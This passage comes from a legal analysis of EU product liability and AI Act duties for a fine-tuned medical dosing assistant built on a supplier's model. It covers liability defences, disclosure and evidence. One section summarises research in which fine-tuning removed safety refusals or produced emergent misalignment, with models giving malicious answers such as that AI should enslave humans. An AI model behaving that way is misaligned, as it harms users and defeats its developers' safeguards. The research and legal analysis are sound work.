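| On the supplier's platform | No | No | Yes |

The defence may still fail where the last column shows it is available. If the integrator downloaded the weights, the supplier would attribute the defect to the assistant's design, since the integrator decided to train a product for home patients on notes about inpatients.

When the integrator fine-tunes the model on the supplier's platform, the instructions limb of the defence also becomes useful to the supplier, because a fine-tuning job is an order for a particular component. The integrator provides the examples, and the supplier trains the model to imitate them. A training file can be as specific as the drawing in the Stuttgart coolant case.

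This argument has limits. If the platform's training method removed safeguards that the notes alone would have left intact, the supplier's own work contributed to the harm, and on a strict reading the defence fails. The same is true if the integrator only asked for "a better dosing model" and the supplier's engineers chose the data. The supplier's position is also weaker if it promised to screen the notes for dangerous examples and did not, although the text of Article 11(1)(f) contains no duty to check.

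### When liability returns to the supplier

Under Article 11(1)(g), a firm that becomes a manufacturer by modifying a product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part that its modification did not affect. According to Ampovska, the original manufacturer remains liable for such parts unless it has another defence.

The integrator cannot use this exemption against the patient's claim, because it is liable as the manufacturer of the whole assistant and Article 11(1)(g) protects only those who are liable as modifiers. The exemption matters more for a firm in the middle of the chain, such as one that downloads a general model, fine-tunes it for medicine and sells the result to makers of health apps. If the patient sues that firm, the firm can try to show that the error came from the original model.

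Unaffected parts are harder to identify in a fine-tuned model than in a physical product. A garage that replaces a car's brakes has not touched its airbags. Fine-tuning, however, may adjust weights throughout the network, and one weight can influence answers on many subjects. A company that trained a model on dosing therefore could not simply say that it had left the model's arithmetic alone.

Some forms of fine-tuning change less of the model. Hacker and Holweg describe adapter tuning, which trains small additional modules for a task, and low-rank adaptation, which adapts the model without retraining the whole network. The company could argue that the original weights are an unaffected part because it stored its changes separately. That argument would be weak if the additions altered the dose, because the answer still results from both sets of weights. The company would have a stronger case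 for the exemption if a separate part of the model, which it did not change, misread a 2 as a 7 in a photograph of test results.

Similarly, under the General Product Safety Regulation, a modifier has a manufacturer's duties only for the part it changed, unless the change affects the safety of the whole product. Ampovska reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines of November 2025, the modifier must show that the effect is limited to that part. This will often be hard to show for a fine-tuned model.

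The supplier has to prove only that the defect *probably* did not exist when it released the model, whereas the modifier's exemption in Article 11(1)(g) does not include the word "probably". If the original model and the fine-tuning both contributed to the defect, neither exemption should apply, and both firms are liable. This fits Hacker and Holweg's general rule that liability follows causation. They hold only the modifier liable if the original model does not produce the harmful output in statistically significant numbers.

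A firm may also distil a supplier's model, which means training a smaller model to imitate its answers rather than building on its weights. Hacker and Holweg generally regard the result as a new model. The supplier is then unlikely to be liable as a component maker, even if the smaller model reproduces the larger one's mistakes, because neither the larger model nor its weights are part of the product.

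### The one-third threshold

The AI Act has its own rules on when a firm that modifies a foundation model takes on a model provider's duties. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the firm becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

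If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, fixed values apply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives them as a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives the earlier draft's value as about 3 × 10²¹, so the final value for models without systemic risk is roughly ten times higher.

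The number of operations needed to fine-tune the dosing assistant would be far below these values. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) the model processes. If the model has 70 billion weights and the integrator trains it three times on 8,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each, the training takes about 10¹⁹ operations. Even the lower of the two final values is about 3,300 times higher.

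The Commission intended this result. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and their duties are then limited to the modification. The threshold does not apply to the original supplier. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, a model remains the same model however much its original supplier trains it after release.

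Hacker and Holweg, who wrote about the draft, accept a high computing threshold only alongside a second test, consequence scanning, which is a structured look at whom the change might harm and how. A firm would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold *or* if the scan revealed major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on biased data or deliberately changing weights to remove safeguards would fail it, however little computing power that took.

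Hacker and Holweg's test suits the dosing assistant better than the Commission's, because it accounts for the danger of inpatient doses for people at home. They also propose that every new provider under the AI Act should count as a new manufacturer under the 2024 Directive, which would give firms one concept to work with instead of two. However, it would be risky to adopt the converse rule, that only new providers could be new manufacturers. If courts then used the Commission's threshold to identify new providers, almost no fine-tuning would make a firm liable under Article 8(2). Hacker and Holweg accept that a modifier may be liable as a manufacturer without being a provider under the AI Act.

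A computing threshold cannot settle civil liability, because it measures how much computing a firm used to fine-tune the model rather than how dangerous the changes are. A firm can make a model recommend lethal doses with a few hundred bad examples, or use a huge amount of computing to teach it Finnish without endangering anyone. The threshold is reasonable in regulation, where authorities need a simple rule for deciding which firms must prepare documentation. But a court hearing the patient's claim has to decide who pays for an injury that has already happened.

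Article 4(18) refers to *rules* on product safety, which makes it harder for the supplier to argue that the guidelines supply the threshold. The guidelines only express the Commission's view of the AI Act, and that view does not bind courts. They also do not define a substantial modification of a product. They identify the provider of a model, using criteria such as generality that are a poor measure of the danger to a patient. The Commission also has to issue separate guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act, but these would concern AI systems rather than models, and Ampovska reported that they were still missing in July 2026.

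## Who must prove where the defect came from?

A patient can see the wrong dose on the screen but not where it came from. The supplier has the model and the integrator has the records, and the component-part defence depends on evidence from both. If that evidence doesn't show where the defect came from, the outcome depends on which party had to prove it.

To hold the integrator liable, the patient need only prove that the assistant was defective and caused the injury. A claim against the supplier also requires the patient to prove that the model was defective and made the assistant defective. The supplier needs the defence only if the patient proves all of this. It must then prove that the assistant's design or the integrator's instructions account for the danger.

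The 2024 Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, which often requires a high degree of probability, according to recital 48. The presumptions in Article 10 can lower that standard for the patient, but no provision lowers it for the supplier. A manufacturer that blames a later change need only show that its explanation is probable, but the component-part defence in Article 11(1)(f) does not include the word "probable".

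### Disclosure under Article 9

A court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The hospital records, the package leaflet and a screenshot of the dose would probably suffice. The duty also covers documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it has, such as a list of all similar errors customers have reported. A court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, if the cost is proportionate.

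Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, so a patient is more likely to obtain test results, error reports and supervised access for an expert than a copy of the model's weights.

Article 9 provides for disclosure only between the claimant and the defendants, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the integrator therefore has no right under the Directive to demand test results from the supplier, which is a good reason to sue both.

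The gap in access to evidence is worse for the supplier. Article 9(2) entitles it to evidence that the patient holds, but the patient does not have the assistant's instructions, document collection or source code. The integrator has them, and Article 9 does not oblige one defendant to disclose evidence to another. The supplier therefore has to prove that the assistant's design was at fault without any right under the Directive to see that design. It must rely on national procedure or on a contract that obliges the integrator to keep logs and hand them over. A supplier that hosts the model has more access, because it receives the integrator's instructions and the retrieved leaflets with each request, but it may have deleted those requests long before the patient sues.

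### The dispute over trade secrets

*Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of written statements for a Bundestag hearing on the German bill, shows how far industry and consumer groups disagree about these rules. Julian Kulaga, for the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK), considered them incompatible with basic principles of German civil procedure, which does not let a party search its opponent's files for material to build a case. He feared that competitors would act through injured claimants to obtain design documents. He also argued that companies would have to keep complete records of their development, because a court might hold a failed test against them if no record showed what they had changed afterwards.

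Kulaga also wrote that a company that does not disclose loses the case. That goes too far, because non-disclosure creates only a rebuttable presumption of a defect, and the claimant still has to prove the damage and the causal link.

His objection about secrecy is more serious. Under the bill, a court can classify information as confidential, but at least one person from each party, and that party's lawyers, must be able to see it. The court can punish misuse with a fine of up to 100,000 euros or up to six months' detention. The fine is a weak deterrent against misusing a company's training methods, which may be worth billions. French courts can restrict a secret to the judge or an expert, and Austrian courts to a court-appointed expert. The DIHK wanted the Austrian model, in which the expert gives the court a summary without the secret itself.

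Gerhard Wagner told the committee that it was too late to object to disclosure itself, because the EU had already decided the matter. But he agreed with industry that Germany urgently needs a procedure in which only the court and neutral experts see the secret. He conceded that this limits the claimant's right to be heard. The limit would be considerable in a case about a foundation model, because the patient would have to accept an expert's conclusion about the model without being able to check the tests behind it.

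Felix Methmann, for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), wanted to add a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins and a right of access to what market surveillance authorities know about a product. Wagner saw little need for a right to evidence before a lawsuit, since a defendant that expects to have to disclose its evidence in court has a reason to show it earlier. He doubted whether the Directive allows national lawmakers to add a right of access to the authorities' information.

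### Does a presumption about the product reach the model?

Article 10 presumes a defect in several situations:

- The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act may supply such requirements.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
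- The claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure, and shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule, in Article 10(4), can also establish the causal link between defect and damage. Under Article 10(3), that link is presumed whenever the defect has been established and the damage is typical of it.

The fourth situation matters most for AI. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a reason for excessive difficulty, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. According to Schmidt-Kessel, who cites Wagner, a causal link is likely if its probability exceeds 50%.

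All these rules concern whether "the product" is defective. If the assistant obviously malfunctions by recommending 10 milligrams instead of 2.5, the court presumes that the assistant is defective. This does not show that the model is defective, because an outdated table or a faulty calculator could equally have caused the error.

A patient can answer that the model is software and therefore also a product, so the presumptions can apply to it directly. This argument is convincing if the patient proves the facts behind the presumption for the model itself, for example by showing that the model misread a correct leaflet. Applying the presumptions to the model also seems necessary where the supplier withholds evidence. If a supplier refused to disclose its test results and the court presumed only the undisputed defect in the assistant, the refusal would have no consequences for the supplier.

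By the same reasoning, the integrator's refusal to disclose evidence should not count against the supplier. Article 10(2)(a) penalises "the defendant" that fails to disclose, and it would be unfair to presume a defect in the model because another company had deleted its logs. Otherwise an integrator could shift part of its liability to the supplier by destroying the evidence.

In his statement, Wagner also pointed out a problem with breaches of safety law. Under Article 7(1), a product that lacks the safety required by law *is* defective, but under Article 10(2)(b) the court only presumes that it is. He thought that these provisions contradict each other and that the Court of Justice would have to resolve the conflict. Until it does, a defendant can hardly know whether evidence that its product was safe in practice would help.

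A patient may also be able to rely on a defect proven in another patient's case. Recital 30 lets a court find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital is meant for especially dangerous products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and may cover a dosing assistant. Copies of one model version are more alike than any two pacemakers, but a defect proven in one integrator's product would help another integrator's customers only if the first court had traced the defect to the model.

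### If the cause stays unknown

If the logs are gone and the experts cannot agree on which part failed, the integrator is still liable, because the assistant was defective either way. Whether the supplier is also liable depends on how much the patient could prove with the available evidence.

If the model, the leaflets and the calculator are equally plausible sources of the defect, none of them is likely to be the source, and the claim against the supplier should fail without the supplier needing the defence. A court that treats Article 11(1)(f) as only a rule of proof would decide the other way. But recital 42 places the burden of proving defectiveness and causation on the claimant, and it would be strange to reverse that burden only for component makers.

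If the patient shows that a defect in the model is the likely explanation, and the court applies Article 10(4) to the model, the supplier bears the burden of proof. The supplier can rebut the presumption by proving that the model was sound, or rely on the defence by proving that the assistant's design was to blame. On a strict reading of the defence, both require much the same evidence, because the supplier must show that no fault of its own contributed.

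### What could an expert find out?

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes existing legal procedures as inadequate for tracing responsibility for autonomous AI agents. That may be true when several companies' agents act on each other's outputs. But this view is too pessimistic for a single product with good logs, because software lets an expert repeat an accident thousands of times without hurting anyone.

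| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, the hidden instructions and the retrieved leaflets | The integrator, and the supplier of a hosted model if it keeps requests | Whether the wrong figure was already in the model's input |
| Calculator and filter records | The integrator | Whether the figure changed after the model's answer |
| The exact model version | The supplier, and the integrator if it downloaded the weights | Whether the same input produces the same error again |
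| Fine-tuning data and settings | The integrator, and the supplier if it ran the training | Whether the notes contained the error |
| Internal tests and reports of similar errors | The supplier | How often the model fails elsewhere |

The expert would read the logs first. These may immediately show where the defect came from, for instance if the retrieved table contained the old maximum dose or the calculator returned 10 milligrams. If the model's input was right but its answer was wrong, the expert would have to rerun the model.

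A single replay proves little, because models normally choose each word partly at random. Answers can vary even when this randomness is switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab switched it off, asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, slightly changes how numbers are rounded. After the researchers rewrote the calculations to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were identical. An expert could rewrite the calculations in the same way, but could not find out how busy the server was when the patient asked.

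Experts therefore have to measure error rates. If the model gives the wrong dose once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 replays have about a 95% chance of reproducing the error at least once. Experts also need the version that the patient used, and suppliers regularly withdraw old models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Other suppliers are not bound by a similar promise, although a claim can arise ten years after a product's release.

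The expert can then change one element at a time, by removing the leaflets, shortening the instructions, replacing the fine-tuned model with the original, or substituting a competitor's model. If the error disappears only when the expert removes the old table, the table caused it. Running the original model without any leaflets or instructions is less informative, because the model is then performing a different task.

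This method breaks down when two elements cause the error together. The following invented results show how often the assistant would give a dangerous dose in 10,000 replays:

| | Without the integrator's fine-tuning | With the integrator's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable model from another supplier | 10 | 30 |
| This supplier's model | 20 | 400 |

The supplier would compare the two figures in the bottom row. Without the fine-tuning, errors fall from 400 to 20, so the integrator's training accounts for 95% of them. The integrator would compare the figures in the right-hand column. With another supplier's model, the same training produces only 30 errors, so the choice of model accounts for more than 92%. Both calculations are correct, and the percentages add up to well over 100% because most of the errors occur only when this model and this training are combined.

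The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the errors by averaging each element's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. It assigns 190 of the 390 errors above the lowest figure to the supplier's model and 200 to the fine-tuning. This split might help the two firms decide how much of the compensation each should pay, but it does not resolve the question in Article 11(1)(f), under which the supplier is liable for either everything or nothing.

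### Experiments on fine-tuned models

The invented table resembles what researchers have found. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models and gave them 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the requests.

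Their second result matters more for an honest integrator. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of harmless training examples, the share of highly harmful answers rose from about 5% to more than 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 16% for Meta's Llama 2. These increases point to the fine-tuning as the cause. But the same examples damaged the two models to different degrees, which suggests that the starting model, or the way its supplier offers fine-tuning, also matters.

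An integrator may not have been able to spot the danger in its data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports selecting 100 examples that looked harmless but resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. After training on them, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples.

These studies measured whether a model still refuses bad requests. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The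 original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a security class. Training the smaller GPT-4o mini on the original examples had almost no effect. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026, which reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* when they fine-tuned open-weight models on subtly wrong answers to health questions. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions became malicious. A very small set of added weights, stored separately from the original model, could produce the effect. An expert could then trace the behaviour to those weights about as clearly as is technically possible, by removing them and watching the behaviour stop.

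Research into the models' internal workings makes the origin of the defect less clear. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models before and after training on bad examples. They found an internal pattern that they linked to villainous characters in the original training texts, and adjusting it strengthened or weakened the malicious behaviour. The bad examples had apparently activated a pattern that the supplier's own training had created. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

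The same kind of comparison can help an expert who has no access to the integrator's training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of original and fine-tuned models on random text and found that the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An expert with both versions of a model could therefore learn that somebody had fine-tuned it on hospital notes, but this would not prove that the fine-tuning caused a particular wrong dose.

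None of these experiments examined a commercial product that had injured someone. Most used extreme or deliberately flawed data, and malicious answers are easier to recognise than a misplaced decimal point. Still, they show that experts can often establish whether fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, but much less often that fine-tuning alone was responsible. The result depends on the comparison, and choosing the right one is not a statistical question. To assess the defence, the court should compare the supplier's model with a sound one given the same fine-tuning, because the supplier has to show that its own product did not contribute. The defence would fail in the invented example, but it would succeed if every comparable model also produced about 400 errors after the same training.

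### Behaviour that nobody could have discovered

A supplier facing such surprising effects might turn to a different exemption, the development-risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), a defendant is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau traces this defence to the debate after the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for pregnant women caused severe malformations in thousands of children. The Commission's 1976 proposal made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. In 1979, the European Parliament wanted to exempt them from liability for such defects. The 1985 Directive adopted the exemption but let member states opt out.

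The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it does not matter what the supplier itself knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the advocate general said that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know of a Manchurian researcher's findings published only in a local Chinese-language journal. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation has made such excuses much harder to sustain. A supplier's unpublished tests may not be accessible to others, but if they revealed the defect, they prove that somebody could discover it. Disclosure of those tests under Article 9 can therefore defeat this defence.

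Manufacturers very rarely, if ever, succeed in using the exemption. Wagner knew of none that had done so in 40 years of German practice. One reason is that in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral-water bottle, the Federal Court of Justice limited the exemption to design defects and missing warnings. The manufacturer could not find the hairline crack in that bottle, but such cracks were a known risk.

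For the same reason, the exemption does not cover ordinary false answers, a well-known weakness of language models. Methmann distinguishes a danger that nobody could recognise from one that people know about but cannot yet prevent, and only the first falls under the exemption. A supplier also cannot easily call a rare error undiscoverable if a few thousand automated tests would have revealed it.

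The exemption is more plausible for unexpected effects of fine-tuning. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to use outdated names for birds. In unrelated conversations, the model then sometimes behaved as if it were in the 19th century and named the telegraph as a recent invention. Similarly, a model that an integrator trains on old clinical notes might start recommending outdated treatments for conditions the notes never mention.

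Whether anyone could have discovered this depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. When the supplier released the model, nobody may have known that old notes on blood thinners lead to outdated advice on asthma. But it has been public knowledge since early 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The bottle case supports using the broader description, because it was enough there that the general danger was known.

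The court considers knowledge at the time of release or while the manufacturer controlled the product. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, so a supplier that can still update its model probably has to follow new research for as long as that control lasts. A supplier that published weights in 2024 and can no longer update them has a better argument than one that still hosted the same model in 2026.

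Izquierdo Grau wants lawmakers to abolish the exemption for AI, or courts to interpret it very narrowly, because manufacturers could otherwise escape liability by arguing that their products are unpredictable. He was writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, which limited the exemption to manufacturers, while the final text extends it to importers and other defendants. But recital 32, on products designed to develop unexpected behaviour, supports his narrow reading.

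Member states can still exclude the exemption. Under the 1985 Directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body. Article 18 lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve a public interest and apply only to specific categories of products. A country proposing one must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

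A member state could therefore abolish the exemption for medical AI, for example, but not for everything. Germany's bill kept the exemption for everything except genetically modified organisms. Wagner supported that choice and thought exclusions for single categories hard to justify, because a stricter rule should apply to all manufacturers or none. Methmann, citing an expert group set up by the Commission, thought companies would be more likely to invoke the exemption as AI spreads. He wanted a compensation fund for victims whose claims fail because of the exemption.

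## What does the AI Act require when a model goes into a high-risk system?

Under Article 10(2)(b) of the EU's 2024 Directive, a court presumes that the dosing assistant was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. The AI Act contains many requirements that could qualify and places most of them on the integrator. This helps the model supplier, because a court looking for the source of a defect will find more rules that the integrator could have broken than the supplier.

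The strictest of these rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The second covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, and that an independent body must check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The dosing assistant is in the second group because it is a medical device, and software that informs treatment decisions normally needs such a check.

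### Who owes which duties?

Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. For the dosing assistant, that is the integrator. Its main duties are:

- Risk management (Article 9): it must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system before release.
- Data governance (Article 10): the data used for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative.
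- Logging (Article 12): the system must be able to record events automatically.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the design must let people supervise the system effectively.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system must reach an appropriate level of each.

The integrator also has to write technical documentation, run a quality management system and monitor the assistant after release.

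The supplier of a general-purpose model owes much less. Under Article 53, it must document the model for the authorities, give information to firms that want to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The information for these firms must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the maximum size of its inputs and the origin of its training data.

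Annex XII does not list error rates, and test results appear only in the documentation for the authorities. A supplier could therefore provide everything on the list without telling the integrator how often the model misreads a table, although it would then struggle to show that it had explained the model's limitations.

Article 55 also requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A misread dose table is an ordinary weakness, not a systemic risk, even if it affects thousands of patients.

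### When do the duties begin?

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the two later dates in this table:

| Duties | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Model suppliers' duties (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |
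| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25, which divides duties between firms, applies from the two later dates because it is in the same chapter as the other high-risk rules.

The dosing assistant went on sale in 2027, so the high-risk duties will apply to it only if the integrator significantly changes its design on or after 2 August 2028. The recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extend this grace period to later units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether the design changes when the supplier replaces a hosted model but the integrator does not change its own software.

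Until then, the supplier has duties under the AI Act that a patient could accuse it of breaching, while the integrator has hardly any. But the integrator must already comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires medical software to be reliable and perform consistently. That regulation does not cover a general model without a medical purpose.

The Omnibus may also reduce the overlap between the AI Act and product laws such as the Medical Device Regulation. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where those laws already provide equivalent protection, and it may then limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The patient would lose little, because a breach of the equivalent rule could raise the same presumption.

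The Act now applies less directly to machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, but Article 25 is not among the provisions those requirements have to reflect. A supplier whose model controls an industrial robot may therefore have no legal duty to agree with the robot's manufacturer on what information to provide.

### Turning a general system into a high-risk one

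Under Article 25(1), a firm becomes the provider of a system it did not develop if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A chain of clinics that subscribes to a general chatbot and offers it to patients as a dosing service has changed the chatbot's purpose, even if it has not altered the software.

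Product liability law is narrower on this point because Article 8(2) of the 2024 Directive requires a modification of the product, and Ampovska did not count use for an unapproved purpose as a modification. The clinics could therefore be the chatbot's provider under the AI Act without becoming its manufacturer under Article 8(2). They would still be liable as a manufacturer if they put their own brand on it.

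Once the clinics become the provider, the chatbot's original provider no longer has that role for this particular system. Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with them instead. The Omnibus spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing

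The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms might be enough. However, this exclusion does not limit the provider's liability to the patient.

The supplier's ban can make an accident more likely, because clinics that ignore it have to assess the chatbot without information about its failure modes. They may breach their own duties as a result, and the supplier can then cite both its ban and their poor risk assessment.

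### The written agreement with the model supplier

Article 25(2) applies only to someone who has already put an AI *system* on the market. An integrator that builds its assistant on a bare model is the assistant's provider from the start. The model's supplier put no earlier system on the market, so Article 25(2) does not apply to that supplier.

When an AI model goes into a high-risk system, Article 25(4) now requires the integrator and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the integrator needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus extended this duty to general-purpose model providers by adding "AI model" to the list of things a third party may supply. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported a provisional agreement on the extension.

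A small integrator can hardly negotiate such an agreement with a large supplier. The supplier's standard terms may meet the requirement that the agreement be in writing, but they do not help the integrator comply if they provide no useful information. If the supplier refuses to offer more, the integrator's safest course is to choose another model, because the integrator remains responsible for the finished system.

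Article 25(4) has no counterpart to the ban that ends the original provider's duties under Article 25(2). Read literally, it requires a supplier to have a written agreement even with an integrator that uses the supplier's model for dosing against the supplier's terms. That would be unreasonable if the integrator hid this use. The more sensible reading is that only the integrator then breaches the Act, by going ahead without an agreement.

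Article 53 exempts suppliers of truly open-source models from the documentation duties unless the models pose a systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts other open-source components from its requirement for an agreement with the builder of a high-risk system, but expressly does not exempt general-purpose models. The supplier of an open-weight model may therefore not have to write documentation for everyone who downloads it, but may still need an agreement with those who build high-risk systems on it, and it may not know who they are. A licence with an information sheet could perhaps serve as that agreement. The European Commission has announced guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which may clarify this.

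The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the maximum fine for breaching most duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the same maximum applies to model suppliers under their own rules. The patient receives none of the fine, but an authority's findings could be useful evidence in a claim for compensation.

### Which breaches raise the presumption?

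Article 10(2)(b) covers only requirements of *product safety*, not every legal duty that a manufacturer might neglect.

Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) divides the AI Act's duties into two groups. Duties on accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and transparency concern the product and should count towards the safety the law requires under Article 7(1). Duties on risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring concern the provider's procedures. The firm doubts that these should count, because a provider can neglect a procedure and still make a safe product. But the report later gives failure to maintain a risk management system as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption.

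These two positions are compatible if breaching a product requirement makes the assistant defective outright under Article 7(1), while breaching a safety procedure only creates a presumption of defectiveness under Article 10(2)(b). The integrator could rebut that presumption by proving that the assistant was safe. This reading would also resolve the contradiction that Wagner saw between the two articles.

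Article 10(2)(b) is an obstacle to this solution because it depends on whether the *product* complies, and an assistant does not manage risks. The patient can answer that the AI Act makes risk management a requirement for the system. Article 8 of that Act requires high-risk systems to comply with the whole section containing Articles 9 to 15.

Human oversight seems to be in the wrong group. Article 14 concerns the system's design, and an assistant that gives a supervising pharmacist no way to stop a dangerous recommendation lacks a safety feature. Logging is an even clearer case. Missing logs do not cause an overdose, but they can make its cause impossible to find. In recital 46, the Council of the EU (2024) and the European Parliament extended the presumption to products that lack legally required means of recording information about their operation.

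The purpose of the requirement narrows the list further. If the integrator tested the assistant on too few patients with kidney disease, its breach of the data rules concerns the danger that injured the patient. A failure to check whether the assistant treats ethnic groups equally has little bearing on an overdose unrelated to ethnicity.

| Duty | Who owes it | Could a breach raise the presumption after an overdose? |
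|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Integrator | Yes |
| Ability to keep logs | Integrator | Yes |
| Data governance | Integrator | Yes, if the gap concerns the danger that caused the overdose |
| Human oversight | Integrator | Probably |
| Risk management | Integrator | Disputed |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Both, for their own product | Probably not |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Supplier | Probably not |
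| Written agreement under Article 25(4) | Both | Probably not |
| Systemic-risk duties | Supplier of a model with systemic risk | Only in unusual cases, such as an attack on a poorly protected model |

### Does a supplier's missing documentation count?

The patient can reasonably argue that Article 53 protects people's safety. The article requires the supplier to explain the model's limitations, and an integrator cannot design around a weakness it does not know about. If the supplier leaves out a dangerous limitation, that can lead directly to an injury.

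The arguments against a presumption are stronger. Article 53 imposes a duty on the supplier rather than a safety standard on the model, and it also applies to a model that only writes advertising slogans. It protects the patient only indirectly, by helping another firm comply with the law. Even if Article 53 did qualify, the presumption would affect the supplier only if the court applied it to the model rather than the assistant.

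The patient can rely on the omission even without a presumption. A court may find a model defective because it came without a warning about a serious weakness, whether or not the supplier breached the AI Act. The patient would have to prove the defect, and the supplier's internal test results would probably be the best evidence.

### Why the integrator is easier to blame

The supplier can check each of the integrator's duties for a breach. It may find a risk assessment that omits kidney disease, tests that used only healthy adults, or a screen that does not let a pharmacist intervene. Each would suggest that the danger came from the assistant's design. The integrator has far fewer rules to cite against the supplier, and a breach of those rules would probably not raise a presumption.

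This imbalance does not formally change the component-part defence, which the supplier still has to prove. A poor risk assessment is evidence that the assistant's design was at fault, but the supplier must also show that the neglected risk is the one that led to the overdose.

A breach by the integrator may even originate in the model. If the model regularly misreads correct leaflets, the assistant is not accurate enough and the integrator has breached Article 15. The model can also put the integrator in breach of Article 10, because the integrator is responsible for the quality of the data behind its system but has probably never seen the supplier's training data. The AI Act makes the integrator responsible for the finished system so that the authorities have one firm to hold to account, which does not mean that the integrator caused every defect in that system.

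### A limit that the integrator ignored

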